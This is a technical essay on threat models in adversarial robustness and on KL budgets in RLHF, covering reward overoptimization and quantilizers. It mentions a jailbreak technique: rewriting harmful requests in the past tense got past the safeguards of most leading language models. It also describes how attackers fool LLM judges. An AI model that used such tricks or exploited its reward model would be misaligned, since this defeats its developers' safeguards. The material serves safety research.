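The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, whose exact score is 73.71%. RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it as number one in June. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 networks on this leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Someone may have trained a better network without submitting it, but the public record has stood for two years.

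*MeanSparse* (2024) reports a higher figure, 75.28%. Its method modifies adversarially trained networks to suppress small variations in their internal features, on the theory that adversarial perturbations depend on these variations more than ordinary recognition does. This raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under the standard four attacks by about 1.5 percentage points. A stronger attack, which uses a smooth approximation wherever part of a network blocks the gradient, then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. An earlier version had a claimed record of 72.08%, but the leaderboard now lists it at 68.94%. Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust model because his comparison uses the scores from the standard attacks.

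This is a small instance of the measurement criticism. Croce and colleagues try to limit the problem by restricting which defences they admit. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often rely on gradient masking. The maintainers also accept results from attacks tailored to one defence, and rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The correction to MeanSparse shows that this works. An error of two or three percentage points is also much smaller than the errors that discredited many early defences.

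Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy robust networks lose on ordinary images. Papers on these networks report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely report how well an undefended network would do. The best undefended network he found for CIFAR-10 scores 99.5%. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% without an attack, so they make about thirteen times as many errors. Part of that gap exists because robustness researchers tend to use older designs. When Bunzel compared each network on the leaderboard with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. He had to use a similar design for more than half the networks, but the gap was about the same for those with an exact match.

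On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the 30 robust networks average 73% accuracy on ordinary images and 47% under attack. The most accurate undefended network in the comparison scores 91% on ordinary images. A company choosing a classifier would accept such a loss only if norm-bounded attacks were a serious threat, and the realism criticism is a reason to doubt that they are.

Basic research may have other benefits. Croce and colleagues list several uses for Lp robustness, including adapting networks to new tasks, making their decisions easier to interpret, and withstanding changes not seen in training. Their evidence for the last use is mixed. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but it can hurt on a particular one. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, their undefended network labelled 74% correctly, while the three hardened ones labelled only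 39%, 31% and 22% correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed keeping the norm ball but removing images whose labels are no longer correct after the attack. The proposal draws on their human study, in which three team members and GPT-4 labelled 2,629 attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and in the rest no object was clear.

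| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The team did not check the images that the network had labelled correctly, so removing invalid images could only raise its score. A person would still do about 17 points better than the network in both columns, so bad labels explain part of the shortfall from 100% but not the gap between the network and people. Rando and colleagues are right to call the problem unsolved. The repair also makes the norm ball less convenient, because people had to look at the images.

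### Toy problems for language models

Many researchers who once worked on image attacks now study language models. A typical attack on these models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safety training. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems in this work are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in the work on images.

They trace one of the differences to the role of the input. An image's correct label depends on its content, so replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not count as an attack. Researchers needed a rule to keep the content the same, and the norm ball was an imperfect one. A jailbreak needs no such rule, because developers want the model never to produce certain content, whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore let the attacker write anything and, in some studies, retrain the model as well. This makes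 the threat model more realistic but leaves no standard problem on which to compare two defences.

It is also unclear which attacks should count. Rando and colleagues give the example of an attacker who puts harmful text in a prompt and asks the model to repeat it. The model then produces harmful content, but the attacker gains nothing and researchers learn of no new weakness.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached similar conclusions. They point out that later studies broke more than 50 published defences for image classifiers and other conventional models, even though the task was simple and the rules were clear. They expect fewer such corrections for language models, because testing takes far more resources and the available attacks are weak. As a result, a flawed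 defence could be trusted for longer.

They propose breaking the problem into parts that researchers can score without dispute. One suggestion is to test whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a secret key only if the prompt contains a particular hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful prompt exists and could measure how close each attack comes to finding it. They also call for public leaderboards and more work on open models, which developers cannot change without notice during a study.

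Both groups want something with the advantages of the norm ball, and both take the main objection seriously. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a simplified problem can give a false sense of security. Some image classifiers that did well against Lp attacks failed when the colours or the weather changed. People also discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past the safeguards of most leading language models of the time. Automatic attacks had not found this weakness, and a benchmark built around them would probably have missed it.

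Rando and colleagues argue that a paper should state whether it is studying real attacks or advancing scientific understanding, both of which they consider good reasons to do research. They are replying to the view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that the extra difficulty is a sign of maturity. They think it is worthwhile to demonstrate a dangerous attack even if nobody can define the harm exactly, but for scientific understanding they favour narrow problems with formal definitions. This division seems reasonable, and it would have avoided much of the original dispute, because the security claims made for norm-bounded defences drew far more criticism than the experiments did.

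### Changing the distance

Other researchers accept that the attacker needs a limit but want a better measure of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed the neural perceptual threat model, which uses a neural network to measure the distance between two images.

Their distance is a form of LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which another team had introduced in 2018. A program runs each image through a network trained to recognize objects and records its activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to a label. Activations in the early layers tend to reflect edges and textures, and those in later layers reflect larger patterns. The program rescales the activations from each layer and joins them into one long list, $\phi(x)$. The distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde{x}$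 is then

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

and the attacker may submit any image for which $d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$.

This is still an L2 ball, but it measures distance between activations instead of colour values. A slight rotation leaves most of a picture's edges and textures recognizable, so it should count as a smaller change under LPIPS than under a pixel norm. The ball can therefore include several kinds of change that people would consider minor, without a separate rule for each. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the altered image can also keep the original's label, so a program can still do the scoring.

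Laidlaw and his co-authors trained classifiers against attacks inside this ball, then tested them on five kinds of attack not used in training, including spatial distortions and colour changes. They counted a prediction as robust only if it survived all five. By that standard, their method was more than twice as accurate as the next best on both CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This is good evidence against a strong version of the coverage criticism, that robustness to one threat model never carries over to others. Robustness appears to carry over much better when the original threat model is broad, though five attacks are a small sample of what an attacker could try.

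The method's weakness is that a neural network computes the distance, and neural networks have adversarial examples. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took an original image and two distorted versions, and used LPIPS and other measures to rank which version was closer to the original. They then altered one of the versions, too slightly for people to see, until the ranking reversed, and found that every measure they tested was vulnerable.

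A learned distance can thus agree with people on most pairs of images but disagree on the pairs that an attacker confined to the ball has reason to search for. Researchers can also train the distance measure against such attacks, but they then need some other way to decide which images are similar. One would expect this from the proof by Tramèr and his co-authors that a perfect distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. LPIPS improves on pixel norms for many purposes, but it moves part of the security problem from the classifier to the distance measure.

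### Dropping the limit

The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 drops the distance limit. Its aim was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, whatever image it receives. Goodfellow, who defended the norm ball as a toy problem, helped organize this replacement for it.

The task is to tell birds from bicycles. The organizers chose it because people can do it reliably for almost any image and ordinary networks already do it perfectly on ordinary photographs, while a hand-written program could not. A defence must answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive the complete model and its training code, and may submit any picture. They break the defence if they find a single picture that every judge agrees is a bird but the model calls a bicycle, or the reverse.

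At least three people judge each picture, and the instructions they receive are strict:

- Each judge must be certain that one object is present and the other is absent, and confident that no other judge would disagree.
- The largest bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or hidden.
- It must be a real bird or bicycle. Toys, drawings and sculptures do not count, although a photorealistic computer image does.

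A defence that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the organizers required each defence to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. It could abstain on the other 20%, and on anything an attacker submitted. It also had to withstand every previously submitted attack. Every few weeks, a review board would pick the most promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the total prize pool, after the board had re-examined all the failed attacks.

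These rules address most of the security criticisms. The attacker does not have to start from a given image or stay close to one. The defender loses after one confident mistake, so the score is no longer an average. The organizers also expected the contest to change, with new attacks published every week so that defenders could respond.

A warm-up with three fixed attacks was to come before the main contest. Two altered individual pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The organizers knew that fixed attacks were a poor test and demonstrated this with a defence, only a few lines long, that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's output to zero or one, which disrupted the attacks without making the model any better at recognizing birds. The main contest would begin once researchers could reliably beat the warm-up. The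 2018 paper is a proposal, published to get comments on the rules, and reports no results from either phase.

A model that survived for 90 days could still make mistakes that nobody had found, and the strength of the evidence would depend on how many skilled people the prize attracted. The rules on abstaining would also let a very cautious model win by recognizing only the most typical birds and bicycles and refusing everything else. Such a model would be useful where a person can take over, as the organizers intended, but less so in a car that has to keep driving.

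The judging rules also exclude some of the pictures that matter most in practice, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van or a bird that takes up a tenth of the frame. The organizers had to leave these out because the judges might disagree about them. The contest thus replaces the limit on distance with a limit on ambiguity, which is better for a test of confident mistakes because it depends on what people can see in the picture and not on how an attacker made it.

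### The cost of labels

Without the norm ball, people have to supply the correct labels. This makes attacks moderately harder. In the contest, attackers can search on their own computers for pictures that the model calls a bicycle, and submit only those that they think the judges will call a bird. At the planned maximum of ten submissions a day, one team could submit 900 pictures in 90 days, which would take at least 2,700 human judgements. However, attackers cannot run a gradient search for pictures that people find unambiguous, because human judgements provide no gradient.

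Defenders lose more because adversarial training needs a correct label for every attacked image, and it creates new attacked images throughout training. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial images, so collecting three judgements on just one altered version of each would take 900 million judgements. In practice, a defender has to train on attacks that stay near labelled images or find a substitute for the judges.

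*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the norm ball with a generator, a network trained to generate new images of any requested class. The method searched the generator's possible images of one class for those that a target classifier assigned to another. The requested class served as the correct label, so the search needed no human help and no starting image. The images it found fooled adversarially trained classifiers, as well as classifiers mathematically proven to be robust inside a norm ball.

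A generator can also make mistakes, and a search for images that the classifier labels differently from the requested class will tend to find those mistakes. If the generator draws something that looks like a 7 when asked for a 1, the classifier is right to call it a 7. Song and his co-authors therefore asked people to check the results, and most of the images showed the requested class. Their method reduces the human work from labelling every attempt to checking a sample, which is probably the best anyone can do without a perfect source of labels.

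Most research on attacks without a limit now concerns language models, where the same problem has become acute. Researchers cannot ask people to read every response, so they usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method. The judges are less accurate than people, and many implementations count any response that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can fool both the judge and the model under test. A defence that filters responses in much the same way as the judge can also earn a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the responses the judge would mark as harmful, and the judge overlooks the harmful ones that the filter misses.

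Attacks are also harder to find. An image attacker can follow the gradient through continuous colour values, but text consists of separate tokens with no small steps between them. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this makes evaluations harder to check. With images, researchers could remove the limit on the attack, and if it still failed, they knew the attack was faulty, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model is robust.

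The same change also helps defenders somewhat. Schwinn and colleagues note that early attempts to detect adversarial images mostly failed, because the perturbations were tiny and the output was only a label. With a language model, a second model can examine the meaning of prompts and responses, and filters of this kind have performed well against harmful requests. But these filters are learned models, like the reward model in RLHF, and an optimizer with access to one can search for its errors.

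## The case for a KL budget

A norm ball is an assumption about what an attacker will do, and a real attacker can ignore it. In RLHF, the developer runs the optimizer, so a KL budget is a setting in the developer's own program. For this reason alone, the criticism that norm balls are unrealistic applies less strongly to KL budgets.

A defender of the budget can also argue that KL divergence is a good quantity to limit. Researchers adopted Lp norms largely because they were easy to work with, but the KL penalty follows from a clearly stated problem. It penalises the policy for behaviour that the reference model would rarely produce, and experiments have linked divergence to true reward.

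### Deriving the optimal policy

The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt $x$, the penalty and the reward combine into one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

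The values in the denominator do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof used in variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is too complicated to calculate.

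Therefore, no policy achieves more proxy reward than $\pi^*$ without diverging further from the reference policy. A policy that did would score higher on the objective, which is impossible because $\pi^*$ maximizes it.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution and reweights each possibility by how well it fits the evidence. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ represents the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated distribution.

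One of their examples is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Compared with the reference policy, this multiplies the ratio between the probability of a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive and that of a text with a 10% chance by nine. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the evidence counts twice, so the factor is 81.

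On this reading, the KL term belongs in the objective even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak et al. call this distribution collapse, and argue that developers would not want it even if that output were the best. A model that keeps a range of outputs also gives some indication of its uncertainty. Korbak et al. point out that other methods match the results of RLHF by minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning, and conclude that the divergence explains RLHF's success better than reward maximization does.

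This is a much better justification than the norm ball has, but it supports the form of the penalty, not any particular size. The three researchers acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. Their account also assumes that the reward is sound evidence, so if the reward model is flawed, $\pi^*$ is the correct result of updating on faulty evidence.

### Rare outcomes

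The main safety argument for a KL budget is that it should stop training from making dangerous behaviour common if the reference policy almost never produces it. Cohen and colleagues state that KL regularization ensures that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy stay very unlikely.

A standard inequality shows how far this is true. Take any kind of output, such as replies that insult the user, and let $p$ be its probability under the reference policy and $q$ its probability under the trained policy. Sorting all outputs into two groups, insults and everything else, discards information, which can only lower the divergence. Therefore

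$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The two sides of the bound are equal if training raises the probability of every insult by one factor and lowers the probability of everything else by another. The bound therefore gives the highest value of $q$ that a budget permits.

Suppose the reference policy insults the user once in a million replies. A budget of 1 nat allows the trained policy to insult the user in up to about 9.5% of replies, a budget of 10 nats in up to about 76%, and a budget of 13.8 nats in all of them. Limiting insults to one reply in a thousand would require a budget of less than 0.006 nats. Ziegler and his co-authors trained their style models to targets of 6 and 10 nats, which are at least a thousand times larger.

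A KL budget gives only slightly more protection against outcomes that are rarer under the reference policy. If the reference policy insults the user once in a billion replies, a policy within a budget of 1 nat can still do so in about 5.9% of replies. With a budget of 10 nats, the reference policy's probability of an insult would have to be below about $10^{-4346}$ to guarantee a rate of no more than one in a thousand.

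These figures contradict the statement by Cohen and colleagues, unless the budget is tiny or "unlikely" means far rarer than one in a million. Cohen and colleagues also make a weaker claim that always holds, which is that an outcome with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under any policy at a finite divergence from the reference. But language models normally give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so this guarantee rarely applies.

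The 76% is a worst case, and training would come close to it only if the reward favoured insults and little else. But the flaw need not be large. Suppose the reward model scores insults like other replies, except that it wrongly adds 1.5 to each of their scores, which is one and a half standard deviations on the scale Ziegler and his co-authors used. With the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, as in their training on news summaries, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an insult by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. If insults were one in a million replies before training, they would then be about 77% of replies. Real training stops short of the optimum, so insults might remain less common than that, but the penalty would not be the reason.

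### Limiting the ratio instead of the average

KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so a budget can permit a very large ratio for some outputs. Best-of-n sampling, a common alternative to reinforcement learning, does not. The program draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An insult can win only if at least one of the draws is an insult, so its probability is at most

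$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of $n$ up to 60,000. At that value, the probability of a one-in-a-million insult can rise to at most about 6%, even if the reward model prefers insults to everything else.

The divergence of best-of-60,000 is also about 10 nats, according to the formula that Gao and colleagues and many others used:

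$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close to correct when each output is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ draws.

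Their work also gives the probability of each output under best-of-n. If no two outputs have the same reward, it is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The gap between $F$ and $F^-$ is the probability of $y$ under the reference policy, and raising both to the power $n$ can widen that gap by a factor of at most $n$. Best-of-n therefore never makes any output more than $n$ times as likely as it was.

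In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule built around this kind of cap. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks possible actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction $\alpha$ of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. In RLHF terms, the trusted distribution is the reference policy and the utility is the proxy reward. A quantilizer with $\alpha$ at 1% samples from the best-scoring 1% of the reference policy's outputs, so no output can be more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy.

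The table gives the highest probability that a one-in-a-million outcome can reach under each method at the same divergence. The best-of-n column uses the standard formula to match divergences.

| Divergence | Any policy within the KL budget | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.0006% ($n$ = 6) | 0.0003% (top 37%) |
| 4.6 nats | 38% | 0.03% ($n$ = 270) | 0.01% (top 1%) |
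| 10 nats | 76% | 6% ($n$ = 60,000) | 2% (top 1 in 22,000) |

At small divergences, the two methods that cap the ratio are thousands of times safer against this outcome. At 10 nats, they still allow the outcome to become far more common than it was, so a ratio cap protects strongly only if the cap is fairly low.

The cap also limits expected harm. Suppose each output has a cost that the proxy reward leaves out, and the average cost under the reference policy is $k$. Because no output becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely, the quantilizer's average cost is at most $k/\alpha$. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this cost limit.

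A KL budget sets no fixed limit on how many times more likely an outcome can become. With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million outcome can become 95,000 times as likely, and a one-in-a-billion outcome 59 million times as likely. The average hidden cost under the reference policy is therefore a poor guide to the cost after training if nearly all of that cost comes from very rare outputs, as with heavy-tailed reward errors.

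Taylor's guarantee also has conditions, set out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). The trusted distribution must have a low average hidden cost. *When to use quantilization* explains that teachers may forget to mention some failures when they write down a reward, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. The proxy reward must also err mainly by being too generous. If it could be too low by any amount, only copying the trusted distribution has a guaranteed minimum performance.

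Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward for as long as possible, but its reward measured how far it leaned forward. In all three tasks, conventional reinforcement learning exploited the flaw, and quantilizers did better by the true measure. A quantilizer using the top 1% also did much better than simply imitating the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The quantilizers were approximations, trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, so the cap on the ratio did not strictly hold.

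*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also recommends quantilizers for agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. It argues that a quantilizer may give up a large amount of observed reward but will often earn more true reward than an ordinary agent.

The computation needed for sampling is an obstacle for language models. Best-of-60,000 needs 60,000 outputs for every reply, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model once and then needs one output per reply. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. A language model that could at most double the probability of each token could still make a 24-token reply nearly 17 million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of situations and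 actions, but a language model has far too many possible texts to list in this way.

### Why KL and not another distance

Even if a KL budget protects less than its defenders hope, it may still be better than a budget based on another measure of distance between policies. Cohen and colleagues compare KL with Lp norms and with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes.

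They object that both ignore the initial probability of an outcome. Raising an outcome's probability from 50% to 50.1% changes the total variation distance by about as much as raising it from one in a million to 0.1%, but the second change produces about 3,000 times as much KL divergence. If the outcome was initially impossible, the KL divergence is infinite.

They also prove a theorem about the policy that earns the most proxy reward within a total variation limit. This policy takes an action more often than the reference policy does only if that action is optimal according to the proxy. With a limit of 5%, for example, a model that writes a single reply would move 5% of its probability from the lowest-scoring replies to the highest-scoring one, however strange that reply was. If the proxy has a flaw that produces an extreme score, the whole 5% goes to exploiting it, even if the reference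 policy is completely trustworthy.

The best policy under a KL penalty instead raises the probability of all the better-scoring outputs, each in proportion to its exponentiated reward. If two outputs have equal rewards, the one that starts with a lower probability ends with a lower one. This is an advantage for KL, but the protection improves only logarithmically with the rarity of the bad outcome. If that outcome starts with a probability of one in a million, a 1-nat budget allows about as much of it as a total variation limit of 9.5%. If it starts at one in $10^{100}$, the same budget still allows about 0.45%.

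The Lp norms in this argument measure differences between two lists of probabilities, not between the colour values of two images, so the argument does not show that Lp norms are wrong for images. KL divergence has a separate advantage over the norm ball because it does not depend on how a program encodes the outputs. If a program reversibly converted every output to a different file format, the KL divergence between two policies would stay the same, because it depends only on how likely each output is and not on what the output means.

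### How true reward changes with divergence

A developer cannot determine from theory alone how much divergence is too much, because that depends on the errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of divergence using a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge outputs throughout training would have been too expensive.

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It scored 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the higher-scoring output in each pair was always labeled as the preferred one. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, setting aside 10% of the labels for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. Most of these experiments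 used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ by method and reward model. Roughly, $a$ represents how much true reward the early optimization adds, and $b$ represents how quickly further optimization reduces that gain.

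For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to the reference policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the fall is slower, and the score reaches that level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the reference policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

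The team chose the first formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, but before running the experiment with 60,000 draws. The formula predicted the results of that experiment well.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave erratically. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

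Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, although the larger policy started with a higher gold score and had less to gain. This suggests that a KL budget set on a small model might also work on a large one, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

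Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error shape the curves. The first is random noise, which makes the proxy reward differ from the true reward by chance. Some outputs then get high proxy scores by luck, and picking the highest scores favours them. In the simple cases they analysed, this makes the gains smaller but never turns them into losses. The fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause, and they think it is mainly the second kind of error, which the reward model makes on unfamiliar text. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in its training data.

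This explanation also suggests that it would help to collect fresh judgements during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current outputs. If the constants stay the same and the distances from each round add together, doing this $k$ times over a total distance $d$ raises the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. The team derived this from their formulas and did not test it.

### What the curves say about a budget

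The experiment is good evidence for limiting KL divergence within one training method. Divergence predicted the gold score smoothly, and because the score peaked, the budget has a clear purpose, which is to stop training before further optimization lowers the score. The radius of a norm ball has never been linked so directly to the quantity people care about.

The relationship between KL divergence and gold score differs between methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n before reaching the same gold score, and also before its gold score began to fall. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is inadequate for comparing how strongly different methods have optimized. A policy can diverge in ways unrelated to reward,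 and a well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget.

This also shows the limits of the worst-case figures for rare outcomes. At 10 nats, a policy could in principle make an insult 76% likely, but much of the divergence in a real reinforcement learning run comes from changes that bring little reward of any kind. Best-of-n has a far better worst case for rare outcomes than reinforcement learning, but it overoptimizes at a lower divergence. The number of nats alone therefore does not determine the risk of either rare outcomes or overoptimization.

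More awkwardly, Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different sizes and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At the same divergence, a larger penalty also raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

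If this holds in general, the benefit of a penalty comes from the divergence at which training ends, and a developer could get the same benefit by monitoring the divergence and stopping in time. That favours a budget over a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly concludes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions. This limit slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty and, for reasons they could not explain, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did.

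The experiment's greatest weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of human raters. The gold model has the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. It also cannot reveal cases in which human raters prefer an answer that only looks good. The team also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and advised against extending the curves to systems that could.

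### Later findings

Later work has supported some of these results and corrected others. Beirami and colleagues cite two further studies in which best-of-n performed very well for its divergence, sometimes better than reinforcement learning. They also cite a later proof that, under certain conditions, best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. Since $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for any given divergence, reinforcement learning's poorer results must come from how the policy is trained, not from the objective.

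Their correction to the divergence formula affects the horizontal axis of the best-of-n curves. Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, so the true divergences may be smaller than those they reported. The error should be negligible for long answers, because each one is extremely improbable, but it could be large for short ones like "A sponge", which may come up many times in 60,000 draws. The correction doesn't change how the gold score rises and falls with $n$, but a developer who read a safe divergence off the curve might set the budget too high.

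Another explanation for overoptimization at moderate divergences, from Cohen and colleagues, is that training tends to amplify simple behaviours that a predictive reference policy never quite rules out. Gao and colleagues had suggested that larger proxies have smaller values of $b$ because they are more robust. The 2026 comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained reward models fits this explanation better than Cohen's, since policies optimized against the adversarially trained ones tended to drift less.

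Both explanations imply that the best budget depends on the reward model and reference policy. A developer who replaces either, or switches from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, would have to find the peak again by collecting new human judgements at several KL divergences.

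## Whether a small KL divergence means a small change in behaviour

Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with the same harmless phrase, and then to continue as the reference policy would after that phrase. If the reference policy opens one answer in a billion this way, every answer the trained policy gives is a billion times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so the KL divergence is $\log 10^9$, or about 20.7 nats.

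Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the reference policy says "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30%. A policy that always says "yes" has a divergence on this question of $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2 nats. The divergence for the phrase is 17 times as large. A budget of 10 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful text, would therefore rule out the phrase but allow the reversed medical advice.

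### Distance and meaning

The phrase resembles a one-pixel shift, which changes nearly every number in an image but leaves the content intact. The reversed answer resembles the small perturbation after which people no longer saw a horse in a picture of a horse. The cause is also the same, since neither measure takes account of meaning. An Lp norm depends only on colour values, and KL divergence depends only on how probable each text is. The similarity criticism therefore applies to KL both when a large divergence leaves the meaning intact and when a small one changes it.

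A very small KL divergence limits how much behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of output can rise or fall by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 77 points at 1.2 nats, where the reversed answer is a change of 70 points. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change. The targets of the OpenAI style models are well above 2 nats.

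The best reply is that a KL budget does not have to track meaning. Its purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, which depends on how well the training data covers the policy's outputs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

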